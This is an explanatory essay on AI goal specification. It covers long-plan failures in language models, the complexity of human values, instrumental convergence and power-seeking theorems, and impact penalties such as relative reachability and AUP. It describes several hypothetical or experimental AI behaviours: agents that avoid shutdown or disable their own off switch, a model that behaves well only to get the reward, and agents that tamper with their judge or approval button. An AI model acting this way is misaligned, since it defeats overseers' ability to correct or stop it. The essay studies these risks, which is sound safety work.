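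Games provide more examples of goals that are short to state, such as "Finish Pokémon Blue." In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro needed about 800 hours to finish that game, and about 400 in a second run after a developer improved the software connecting the model to the game. In another test, ARC-AGI-3, the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and goal of each game by experimenting. Because none of the games come with instructions, the length of the instructions can't explain why some are harder than others.

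### Finding a plan and carrying it out

The Tower of Hanoi needs little search once an agent knows the rule for moving the discs, so it is a good test of whether language models can carry out long plans. In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models on this puzzle and three others. The models had to write out every move. They solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of discs increased. Including the solution method in the prompt hardly helped, which suggests that finding the method wasn't the main difficulty.

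Plan length alone didn't explain the failures either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but it failed at a puzzle about ferrying three pairs of people across a river, which takes only 11 moves.

Critics objected to the scoring. Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of the larger river puzzles had no solution, yet the models were marked wrong for not solving them. Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space for their answers. When asked for a short program that prints the moves, they could write a correct one for the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs.

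Output limits can't be the whole explanation. If each move takes about ten tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), a solution for ten discs takes about 10,000 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. In July 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the puzzle in stages, and the models still had trouble at around eight discs. On river puzzles that had solutions, however, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs of people.

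Small errors add up over a long plan. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes an n-disc puzzle without a mistake with probability

p^(2^n − 1).

With p = 99.9%, the chance of getting every move right is 88% for seven discs, 36% for ten and about 6 in a thousand trillion for fifteen. Accuracy can therefore collapse suddenly even if the model is equally good at every move. To have a 50% chance with 20 discs, the model could make no more than about one error per 1.5 million moves on average.

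*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, November 2025) showed that an agent can avoid this problem. Its system used a small language model to make all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disc puzzle correctly. Each call to the model covered a single move and included the current position and the rule to follow. For every move, the system kept calling the model until one answer was several votes ahead of the others.

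Suppose each call is wrong 1% of the time, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer. If an answer has to lead by k votes to win, the chance that the wrong one wins is

1 / (1 + 99^k).

With a lead of four votes, the chance of an error on any one move is about one in 96 million, so the chance of a million moves without an error is about 99%. The system needs only a few calls per move, so the total number of calls grows roughly in proportion to the length of the plan.

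The voting worked because the researchers had supplied a rule that determines the correct move in every position. Without such a rule, a majority of calls could agree on a bad move. Voting on the first digit of the safe's six-digit code would be useless, because the model's input contains no information about which digit is right.

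## Is a one-sentence instruction really a simple goal?

The system that solved the 20-disc puzzle had everything it needed in writing. People rarely give such complete instructions. "The usual, please" is enough in a café where the staff know the customer, but a new waiter wouldn't know what to bring.

The conditional complexity K(goal | reader) is the length of the shortest description that specifies a goal, given everything the reader already knows. If a waiter remembers the orders of 1,000 regulars, ten bits are enough to pick out any one of them, whether it is a black coffee or a page of dietary requirements. A waiter who remembers none of the orders would need the whole page for the second one.

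The missing information still has to come from somewhere. A program that writes out what the reader knows and then uses it to decode the instruction will produce the goal, so

K(goal) ≤ K(reader) + K(goal | reader) + c,

where c is a constant. Suppose two people memorise the dictated number, with its complexity of about 33,219 bits, and one later tells the other to "type our number". If the instruction carries 50 bits, the reader's memory has to supply roughly the other 33,169. The length of an instruction that works therefore puts an upper limit on K(goal | reader), but not on K(goal).

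### Wishing somebody out of a burning building

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) imagines giving a goal to the Outcome Pump, a device with no information about its user. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. It can also make some outcomes more likely than others. If it resets time after 99% of heads and 1% of tails, a fair coin lands tails 99 times as often as heads.

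A fire has trapped the user's elderly mother, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, can't go in after her. The pump doesn't understand English, so the user shows it a photograph of her and sets it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck.

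Both outcomes get her out of the building. A human rescuer would never consider them, so the user doesn't think to forbid them. Yudkowsky's other examples show how much else the sentence leaves out.

| Outcome with the mother outside | What the user also wanted |
|---|---|
| An explosion throws out her body | She is alive |
| She survives with terrible burns | She is healthy |
| A giant purple monster carries her out | The rescue doesn't traumatise her |
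| She lands on a desert island | She can still see her family and friends |
| The family dog fetches a firefighter, then a car kills it | The dog lives too, if possible |
| Somebody else dies in her place | Nobody else pays with their life |

Other cases are harder to judge, such as when the person who dies in her place is a convicted murderer, or when she has an illness that will kill her in 18 months anyway. A brain is finite, so a finite description could cover all the judgements its owner would make. But Yudkowsky argues that this description is long, and that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

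That seems too strong, even for the pump. One reader objected that people leave burning buildings by ordinary rescue far more often than by explosion. Suppose that without the pump, the mother has a 10% chance of being rescued and a one in a million chance of being thrown clear by an explosion. If the user asks only for her to be 100 metres away in 20 minutes, the pump removes the outcomes in which she isn't and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged, so rescue is still 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. But if the user sets a deadline of five seconds, no rescuer can meet it, and only freak events are left. Favouring ever greater distances has a similar effect.

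In the 20-minute version, the normal course of events fills in what the user left out. That works for rescues because they are fairly common, but it would help much less with "cure Alzheimer's disease", because there is no normal way for that to happen.

### The complexity of value

An Arbital article states the general thesis, known as complexity of value. It holds that for any practical way of building an AI system, nobody can reliably write its preferences as a short specification and get acceptable results. The orthogonality thesis allows a capable agent to have a terrible goal, but it doesn't imply that a good goal is long. Three further claims would together support the complexity thesis:

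- What people value consists of many independent facts.
- No simple principle generates those facts, and no simple instruction happens to produce equally good outcomes.
- Value is fragile, so an agent with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it.

The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom and adventure. If we shortened the list by treating some items as means to others, we could lose the items we removed. Freedom often makes people happier, for example, but a powerful agent that cared only about happiness would look for more effective means than freedom. It might make huge numbers of brains and set them all to maximum happiness.

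Explaining "worthwhile happiness" to such an agent could take a long time. It might first propose filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some corrections, it might suggest a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. If we object that relationships should be real, it still needs to know what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds information the agent couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones.

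The article also argues that we should expect attempts to reduce human values to a simple principle to fail, because almost no long string has a much shorter description. This argument is weak because it treats human values like a string picked at random, when they could be more like the digits of π, which a short program can generate.

The article itself mentions that a Turing machine with perhaps 100 states might find human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories until one produced a species similar to ours. Human values would then have low Kolmogorov complexity but great logical depth. The thesis covers only practical and acceptable methods, which excludes this program because it would need an absurd amount of computation and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species.

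The claim that human values are fragile is also open to question. Typical examples leave out something essential, such as the requirement that someone be conscious to enjoy the happiness. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has pointed out that these are rather specific ways for values to be slightly different. A specification that put 5% too much weight on adventure would presumably do far less harm.

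### Writing a goal down, understanding it and pursuing it

Bostrom wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to create an AI that counts grains of sand or makes paperclips than one with human-like values. This is surely right if programmers have to write the goal by hand. A test for a good life would be much harder to write than a test for paperclips, which would already be hard.

Developers now start by training language models on vast amounts of human writing, which contains detailed descriptions of human values and few arguments for turning everything into paperclips. Human-like judgements may therefore be easier to produce than an exclusive focus on paperclips. But a model that makes such judgements may not act on them, so it helps to distinguish three tasks.

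Writing a goal down means producing an explicit test or score that people can inspect and run. Understanding it means being able to predict which outcomes would satisfy it. Pursuing it means choosing actions because they lead to it. A thermostat pursues a temperature without understanding anything. Many people understand that evolution favoured sex because it leads to children, but still use contraception.

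Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* warns that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that the program might be a poor match for what its makers intended. It discusses machines that learn what to value, for instance from labelled examples. The written part of the goal could then be as short as "find out what these people want and do it". The Arbital article calls such solutions "meta" and doesn't treat them as evidence against complexity of value. They are short because most of the information comes from the people the machine studies.

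However, watching people doesn't provide all of that information. Suppose Anna turns off her alarm every morning and misses her train. She may want to catch the train but be bad at getting up. She may want to miss it and be an excellent planner. Or she may want nothing and simply turn off alarms. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so we couldn't tell which is right however long we watched her.

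Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows that several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In one, the person has no preferences, only a planner that produces the observed behaviour. In another, the person gets one point for whatever they do, so every action is perfect. A sensible explanation is probably more complex, because it has to specify the details of human biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People often agree about what others want, so the paper concludes that they must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. An agent needs some of these assumptions too before "do what Anna wants" can be a short instruction.

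### Barnett and Yudkowsky on what language models changed

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argues that language models should make people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, more optimistic. Barnett accepts that they never expected an advanced AI to have trouble understanding human values. But they also said it was hard to write down a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. GPT-4 already gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, so Barnett expected people could soon use a model's answers as that function.

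This is more than understanding, because a system could understand our values and still lie about them or stay silent, whereas people can read and check a model's answers. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. A year later, Barnett restated the main point, which is that many people around 2015 expected an AI to follow its stated goal rigidly and literally, but language models usually do what their users mean.

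In a 2024 note, Yudkowsky wrote that the original essay was about the complexity of what a superintelligence would have to want, not what it could predict or understand. Elsewhere, he compared better understanding to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need good bearings, but making them doesn't bring it much closer to working.

Another exchange was about description length. Someone summarised Barnett's side by saying that a very short program, "call GPT and ask it what's good", can now point to human values. A critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short. Others replied that a stranger on the phone would be slow and lack context, while a model built into the agent could follow every decision.

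A short instruction that tells an agent to satisfy a judge is only as reliable as the judge. An agent that searches for the outcome its judge rates highest will consider many outcomes that neither the judge nor anyone else has seen. The agent is sure to do well only if the judge's scores are nearly right on every outcome, and a judge that does well on ordinary ethical questions may be very wrong about some strange ones. Yudkowsky adds that the judge has to exist physically, so an agent could drug the person who presses the approval button or build a robot to press it. Barnett is more optimistic that supervisors can stay in control, partly because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one.

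I think Barnett is right that language models have made writing down values much easier than it looked in 2007. That removes one obstacle, but Yudkowsky is right that it doesn't show how to make an agent pursue those values. Whether writing down values was ever central to MIRI's case is largely a historical question, and Barnett says current arguments matter far more.

### Is a complex goal harder to instil?

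In the essay series *Against Muddling Through*, Joe Rogero argues that giving an AI a particular goal probably gets harder as the goal's algorithmic complexity grows. Rogero thinks intelligence has a simple core, searching for the actions that best achieve something and then taking them, while human values would take far more than a few pages to describe. Rogero therefore considers "good" a smaller target than "smart". The claim is that it is hard to give an AI a complicated goal chosen in advance, not that complicated goals are rare.

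Information theory supports a modest version of this claim. If trainers give m yes-or-no answers about what they want, those answers can distinguish at most 2^m goals. A goal with K(goal | learner) = N therefore needs at least about N answers. But this minimum grows only in proportion to N, and collecting a million answers is feasible.

Making sure that the answers cover everything is harder. If they leave 50 bytes undecided, 2^400 versions of the goal still fit them. The Arbital article explains why this problem might be worse for values than for facts. Factual reasoning may have a simple core, so a species that evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes could later discover general relativity. If values have no such core, good behaviour on familiar moral problems may not carry over to new ones.

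One objection to Rogero is that absolute complexity is the wrong measure. A trained model already represents much of the world, so K(goal | model) can be small even if K(goal) is enormous. However, the descriptions of undesirable goals get shorter too. Suppose each extra bit in a goal's description halves the chance that training produces it, and that the intended goal takes 5,000 bits while a rival that fits the training equally well takes 4,990. The rival is 1,024 times as likely, and this ratio stays the same if a better model of the world cuts the descriptions to 50 and 40 bits, because the difference is still 10 bits.

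An agent with a different goal from the one its developers intended can still do well in training if it works out that its trainers reward good behaviour and acts accordingly. Critics reply that developers control the training and can reward good conduct as consistently as they reward accurate predictions. Consistent rewards should help when a wrong goal leads to visibly wrong behaviour, but not while the agent is behaving well just to get the reward.

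Complexity also matters less if training gives developers no control over goals. Even a 100-bit goal would then turn up by chance only about once in 10^30 attempts. So Rogero's claim matters most when developers have enough control to instil a simple goal but not a complex one. Rogero doesn't treat the claim as decisive, and thinks it matters more how hard good goals are to achieve in practice.

### Would a more intelligent mind have simpler goals?

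Richard Ngo lays out an argument that goals might become simpler as agents become more intelligent. Ngo presents it as a reconstruction of Yudkowsky's ideas, without necessarily endorsing it. Intelligence involves finding patterns, which let an agent describe the world more briefly. If beliefs and goals aren't cleanly separate, the same process should also compress the agent's goals.

Ngo expects the simplest goals to apply everywhere and to be ones that an agent can evaluate by adding up scores for many tiny regions of space. An agent could count small molecular shapes this way, but it can't measure how much freedom there is in a cubic nanometre. Limiting the goal to one room would make its description longer. Taken to the extreme, a preference for simpler goals would produce an agent that fills the universe with tiny, meaningless "squiggles".

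Critics answered that a shorter description needn't mean a simpler goal. An agent that has to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10 may learn to describe its goal as "choose an even number". The description is shorter, but the same five numbers satisfy the goal.

Ngo replied that some goals don't translate neatly. Somebody who wants to reach the edge of the earth, and then learns that it is round, could keep the old goal only by describing an imaginary flat world in detail. It would be simpler to adopt a new goal, such as going into space. This is a good example of how learning can change a goal, but it doesn't show that the new goal will be a squiggle.

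Comparisons between animals suggest the opposite trend. A dog's goals seem more complex than those of a single-celled organism, and a human's more complex than a dog's. More intelligent agents can describe familiar things more briefly, but they also notice new things to want.

Compressed knowledge also takes time to use. A park ranger who learns about evolution could in principle forget many facts about animals and work them out again when needed, but remembering them is quicker. Ngo accepts this and weakens the first premise to the claim that more intelligent agents organise their knowledge around simple principles, without necessarily storing less of it.

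Ngo is most persuaded by the objection that agents would try to keep their existing goals, even if this made them somewhat less intelligent. Bostrom's point about storage requirements doesn't answer this objection, because it gives an agent no reason to delete the parts of its utility function that guide its everyday choices.

### Guessing and asking

An agent with an incomplete instruction can guess the rest or ask. If the instruction has eight equally likely readings, a guess is right one time in eight, while three well-chosen yes-or-no questions will identify the right one.

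Language models guess unstated requirements much better than chance, but not reliably. In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), Chenyang Yang and colleagues left requirements out of prompts and found that models met them anyway 41.1% of the time. When the researchers changed the model or the prompt's wording, performance was twice as likely to get worse if the prompt left requirements out. Writing every requirement into the prompt didn't reliably help, because the models had trouble following so many at once.

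Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) tested whether coding agents ask for missing information. They shortened real reports of software problems, leaving out important details, and gave the full reports to a simulated user who could answer questions. The agents tended not to ask unless explicitly encouraged to, and they had trouble telling complete reports from incomplete ones. When they did interact with the user, they performed up to 74% better than agents that had only the shortened report.

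Asking helps only if the agent knows what to ask. Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang built a test called QuestBench (2025) from problems that lack exactly one necessary fact. Some were blocks-world planning problems with part of the starting position missing. Leading models chose the right question only 40–50% of the time on logic and planning problems, even though they could often solve the complete versions.

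An early guess about missing details can also hurt a model's later answers. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them one at a time. Average performance fell by 39%. Models did almost as well with all the pieces at once as with the original instructions, so the drop came mainly from revealing the pieces gradually. The models tended to assume the missing details, attempt a full answer too soon, and keep relying on it after learning more.

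All of these tests used models that are now at least a year old. In a February 2026 report on how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This comparison doesn't show how often the agent guessed wrongly without asking, or how many of its questions were worth the user's time.

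## Does a simple goal have few side effects?

An agent can ask its owner which lamp to switch on, but the two of them can't list everything in the flat that should stay as it is. In a STRIPS problem with 40 facts, the goal "the lamp is on" fixes one fact and leaves 39 free, so 2^39 (about 550 billion) final states satisfy it. Each further fact in the goal halves that number.

An agent with a short plan won't reach most of those states. If each action changes at most two facts, a plan of three actions changes at most six, even if the goal permits more changes. A plan of a million actions could change all 40 facts. An agent's side effects therefore depend on its plan, and the length of the goal doesn't determine the plan. With the "finish" action, for example, an agent has a one-fact goal but can still follow the same plans and break the same vases.

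### Stating what stays the same

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met a related difficulty, called the frame problem, while describing actions in logic. They wanted to prove that one person could telephone another by looking up the number and dialling it. To complete the proof, they had to add the premise that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With n actions and m facts, they might need m × n premises of this kind. For 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that is 100,000 premises, nearly all stating that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

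STRIPS avoids having to list everything an action leaves unchanged by assuming that the action changes only the facts listed as its effects. The same convention doesn't work for goals. If a robot's goal were "the lamp is on" and everything the goal leaves out had to stay the same, the robot couldn't cross the room to reach the lamp, because the goal doesn't mention where the robot should be.

In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni proposed giving planners two kinds of extra condition:

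- "Don't disturb C" means that if C is true at the start, it must be true after every step.
- "Restore C" means that if C is true at the start, it must be true at the end, although it can be false in between.

"Restore" lets the robot open a closed door as long as it closes the door again, while "don't disturb" requires the door to stay closed throughout. Weld and Etzioni were also thinking of software agents, such as one that deletes files to free up disk space. Its user could tell it not to disturb any file that has no backup. That one instruction protects every such file, so a protection can be much shorter than a list of what it protects. But the user still has to think of backups before the agent starts deleting, and if no file has a backup, the agent may be unable to free any space.

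### Different goals, similar means

Some side effects are predictable even when we don't know an agent's goal. Bostrom argues that some things help with almost any final goal, so intelligent agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. For example, a robot needs a charged battery whether its goal is to switch on lamps or to count grains of sand. Other things that help with most goals include survival, keeping the same final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

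Arbital describes an agent that wants only paperclips but studies electromagnetism because that would help it make them. A short utility function therefore doesn't keep an agent's behaviour simple.

Bostrom attaches several conditions to the thesis. Better reasoning isn't always worth the resources it takes. For instance, a sea squirt larva swims until it finds a rock to live on, then attaches itself and digests part of its own brain. An agent might also deliberately change its goals, for example to convince a partner that it will keep a promise. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further and argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

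Limiting a goal to a small place doesn't necessarily limit the resources an agent would use to pursue it. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent agent that cares only about its home planet. It could still use matter from other solar systems to build defences, or computers that work out better ways to run the planet. This assumes that resources are easy to collect, which might not be true for an agent with rivals or poor technology.

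### Exactly one million paperclips

Asking an agent for a fixed amount of something may not limit how much it does. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI system told to make exactly one million paperclips. Suppose its utility is 1 if there are exactly a million and 0 otherwise. After making and counting them, it concludes that there is a 99.9% chance that the number is right, because it could have miscounted or its memory could be wrong. If each further check would find and correct nine tenths of the remaining errors, the next check would raise that chance to 99.99%, so the system can increase its expected utility by continuing to check.

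| Checks so far | Chance that the number is wrong | Expected gain from one more check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00009 |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000009 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0000009 |

Each further check gains the agent less, but the gain never reaches zero. A maximiser takes the option with the highest expected utility, however small the difference, and nothing else in the world affects this agent's score. It therefore keeps checking, and acquires more equipment whenever that would make the checks more reliable. The number of paperclips in the goal hardly matters, because the checks use up the resources. Bostrom's 2012 paper makes the same point about endless checking with a goal of 32 paperclips, and *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, makes it with ten.

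The argument assumes that checking uses up nothing the agent values. If each check lowers the score by a millionth, the agent stops after three, because a fourth would add only nine tenths of a millionth before the penalty. But a penalty discourages the use of only the resources it covers. If the designers penalize electricity use and forget about people's time, the agent has a reason to make people do the counting.

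Allowing a margin, such as 999,000 to 1,001,000 paperclips, doesn't solve the problem, since the agent can still be uncertain whether the number is within the margin. A threshold on the probability of success helps more. If the agent accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, building one factory and stopping is good enough, and the agent has no reason to check again.

However, the plan that turns the planet into counting equipment also has at least a 95% chance of success, so it is acceptable too. Bostrom notes that if the agent thinks of this plan first, it can stop searching and carry it out. The threshold permits modest plans but gives the agent no reason to prefer them. Telling the agent to choose the acceptable plan with the fewest actions might not help, because "start a second agent that maximises the chance of success" takes very few actions.

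In 2016 Jessica Taylor suggested another way to limit how strongly an agent optimises. A "quantilizer" starts with a range of plans, such as those human workers would come up with, ranks them by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the workers. If one in a million of their plans would be disastrous and q is 1%, the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000. As q shrinks, the agent behaves more like a maximiser and this guarantee weakens. The guarantee also depends on starting with plans that are mostly safe, which is difficult for a task no human worker could do.

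### Why most goals favour open options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the instrumental convergence thesis into a theorem. Their agents move between a finite number of states and receive a reward in each. One of their examples works like a robot in a corridor with three ways out:

- It can shut down, which puts it in the state Off forever.
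- It can enter the left room, which has two spots, L1 and L2. It can stay at L1, but each time it visits L2 it has to go back to L1.
- It can enter the right room, which also has two spots, R1 and R2. It can stay at either one or move between them.

The robot can't leave a room once it has entered. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)],

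where the average covers many possible reward functions. V(s) is the total reward that the best policy collects from s onwards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the robot can't influence. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. In Off, the robot can only get Off's reward, which averages 1/2. In the right room, it can choose the better of two spots, and the higher of two random numbers averages 2/3. In the left room, it can collect a high reward at L2 only every other step.

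| State | Power | Power when γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| L1 | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.59 |
| R1 or R2 | 2/3 | 0.67 |

Now suppose the robot cares only about its average reward over an unlimited time. It can stay in any of four states (Off, L1, R1 and R2). If we shuffle any set of distinct rewards among the states in every possible way, Off has the highest reward of the four in only a quarter of the shuffles, so the best policy avoids shutting down in at least three quarters of them. Turner and colleagues had proved this for at least half, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the figure to three quarters. In Pac-Man, a living player can reach far more final positions than one who dies at once, and the paper suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

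The general proof uses swaps. If we exchange L1 with R1, L2 with R2, and the entrances to the two rooms, every future available in the left room becomes one available in the right room. The right room also has an extra option, since the robot can stay at R2. If a reward function makes it better to go left than right, swapping its rewards in the same way gives one that makes it better to go right, and two different reward functions never turn into the same one. So among all the shuffles of a reward function, at least as many favour going right as going left. The theorem applies whenever two actions lead to separate parts of the environment and one part contains a copy of the other in this sense.

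The tendency therefore comes from the layout of the environment, and it can even protect objects. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break a vase immediately, because a robot can do more in a room with an intact vase, including breaking it later. But this is a claim about most reward functions, and a robot that scores points only for the lamp gains nothing from the options an intact vase provides.

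The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, extends the theory to policies that agents learn. The original paper only conjectures that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. It also acknowledges that designers try to choose good reward functions, so not every shuffle is equally likely in practice.

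### Giving simple goals more weight

Most shuffled reward functions are long lists of arbitrary numbers that nobody would write down. We could instead give a reward function R the weight 2^(−K(R)), so that each extra bit in its shortest description halves its weight. Turner has sketched what follows. If R favours shutting down, then "R with these states swapped" favours staying on, and it takes at most c more bits to describe, where c covers the swap and the code that applies it. Every reward function that favours shutting down therefore has a partner with at least 2^(−c) times its weight, so

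total weight in favour of staying on ≥ 2^(−c) × total weight in favour of shutting down.

If c is 10, the ratio is at least about one in a thousand. If c is 100, it is at least one in 10^30, which guarantees almost nothing. A critic pointed out that the extra code has to describe the environment to find a suitable swap, which would take well over 100 bits even in a very simple case. Turner replied that the true ratio is probably far higher, because the bound counts only one partner for each reward function and many other swaps would work. This is plausible but unproven, and in some programming languages, shutting down would have an unusually short description.

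A simple goal such as "the lamp is on" also differs from a shuffled one in that it gives the same score to half of all possible states. If the lamp stays on by itself, the robot loses nothing by shutting down afterwards, but if a child keeps switching it off, the robot has a reason to stay on and guard the switch. The goal is the same in both cases, and we can't tell which case the robot is in by counting reward functions.

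Turner no longer endorses the broader speculation that accompanied these results. Turner now argues that, in practice, a reward mainly adjusts a neural network during training, and that we shouldn't assume it becomes the network's goal.

### How much can we predict?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers agents with randomly chosen desires and finds that they are biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve their desires and choices that give them more options later. The second and third biases resemble items on lists of convergent goals, but a preference for having more options isn't in itself a preference for power over people.

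*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends more of the original idea. It describes an agent's options as lotteries, each of which gives every possible outcome a probability. If action A makes available every lottery that action B does, and at least one more, then an agent with random goals is more likely to choose A than B. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. If A extends the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is virtually certain to choose A, even at some risk of a bad outcome.

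But most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, and having more options may not matter much. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes.

| Lottery | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down offers two lotteries, and the first is the same as Up but with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped. Despite the extra option, an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 should go up, and one that prefers outcome 2 should go down. The extra option helps only agents that would have gone down anyway, so an agent with random goals is equally likely to go either way. Tarsney concludes that the convergence of goals may have limited value for prediction, except for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

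*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) objects to counting reward functions. Suppose we replace Off with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the robot can move between but never leave. There it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states, it contains 97 of the 100 places where the robot can stay, so about 97% of shuffles favour going there. Either designers can make most agents harmless by adding Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland's states as much the same. In the second case, we can't infer much from Off being only one state.

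This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions about real agents from the count alone. It doesn't affect the more basic point that a robot that is switched off can't guard a lamp.

Thorstad also distinguishes between finding something useful and pursuing it by any means. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but that wouldn't lead Thorstad to rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Thorstad applies this distinction to Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

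Although one conversation is weak evidence about how an agent would act, it illustrates why a short instruction may be safe when the agent that receives it already cares about other things. But an agent whose utility function is only about paperclips lacks the other values that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank.

### When extra words help

Suppose the direct route to the lamp takes 10 seconds and knocks over the vase, and the route around the vase takes 12 seconds. The table shows the best routes for each goal.

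| Goal | Best route |
|---|---|
| Switch on the lamp | Either |
| Switch on the lamp as fast as possible | Through the vase |
| Switch on the brass reading lamp beside the grey armchair, at its second-brightest setting, as fast as possible | Through the vase |
| Switch on the lamp within a minute | Either |
| Switch on the lamp, but spare the vase | Round the vase |

The third goal is the longest, but the added details aren't about the vase and don't protect it. The words "as fast as possible" put the vase at risk because they make saving two seconds worth more than anything the goal leaves out. If somebody moves the vase to a shelf, all five goals are harmless to it. Adding words helps when they mention something at risk or reduce how hard the agent pursues the goal. Other additions can increase the risk, for example by ruling out the only safe route.

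### Penalising impact

Designers can't list everything that might be at risk, so some researchers have tried to penalise side effects in general. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a measure called relative reachability. It compares the current state s with a baseline state b, such as the one the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

penalty = (1/N) × the sum, over all N states x, of max(0, reach(b, x) − reach(s, x)).

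Here reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x immediately, 0 if it can never get there, and in between if it takes longer. The penalty is the average loss of reachability. The agent subtracts β times this penalty from its reward, and the designer chooses β.

Suppose the flat has four states, since the lamp can be on or off and the vase intact or broken. For simplicity, let reach be 1 for any state the robot can get to at all. From the baseline, with the lamp off and the vase intact, the robot can reach all four states. After it switches on the lamp, it can still reach all four, so the penalty is 0. After it breaks the vase, it can reach only the two states with a broken vase, so the penalty is 1/2. If the robot loses 0.01 points each second, it loses an extra 0.02 by going round the vase. It will go round if β is more than 0.04 and the penalty applies once.

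The formula is short and has no term for the vase, so it can protect things its designers didn't think of. But it can do this only if the description of the states includes those things. If the description leaves out the vase, the agent gets no penalty for breaking it. If the description records every speck of dust, almost any movement makes some states unreachable.

The choice of baseline causes further problems.

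| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent stops other people from changing things |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes the benefits of its own work |
| The state if it did nothing for just the current step | It can overlook delayed effects, and doing nothing may itself be dangerous, as it is when driving |

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the first two failures in small grid worlds with conveyor belts. An agent that used the starting state as its baseline took a dish of sushi off the belt before a person could eat it. In another test, an agent that used the second baseline earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, then put the vase back on the belt because it would have broken without the agent's help. Relative reachability with the third baseline avoided both failures.

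Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, works in a similar way but measures the agent's ability to achieve other goals. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner describes starting with a partial goal, such as crossing a room, and subtracting a penalty for changes in that ability. For an action a, the penalty is

the average, over the other goals i, of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|,

where Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could do at goal i after taking action a. The agent subtracts λ times this penalty from its reward. In the early experiments, the other goals were random reward functions, so nobody had to say what mattered.

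In 2020 Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli reported that AUP avoided the unwanted side effects in all five of their grid worlds. In one of them, an agent penalised only for losing abilities disabled its own off switch, because staying on increased what it could achieve. Full AUP also penalises gains, which discourages the agent from acquiring power it doesn't need. A later study used SafeLife, a set of larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which agents can easily wreck patterns of living cells. With a single random extra goal, the AUP agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, but not all.

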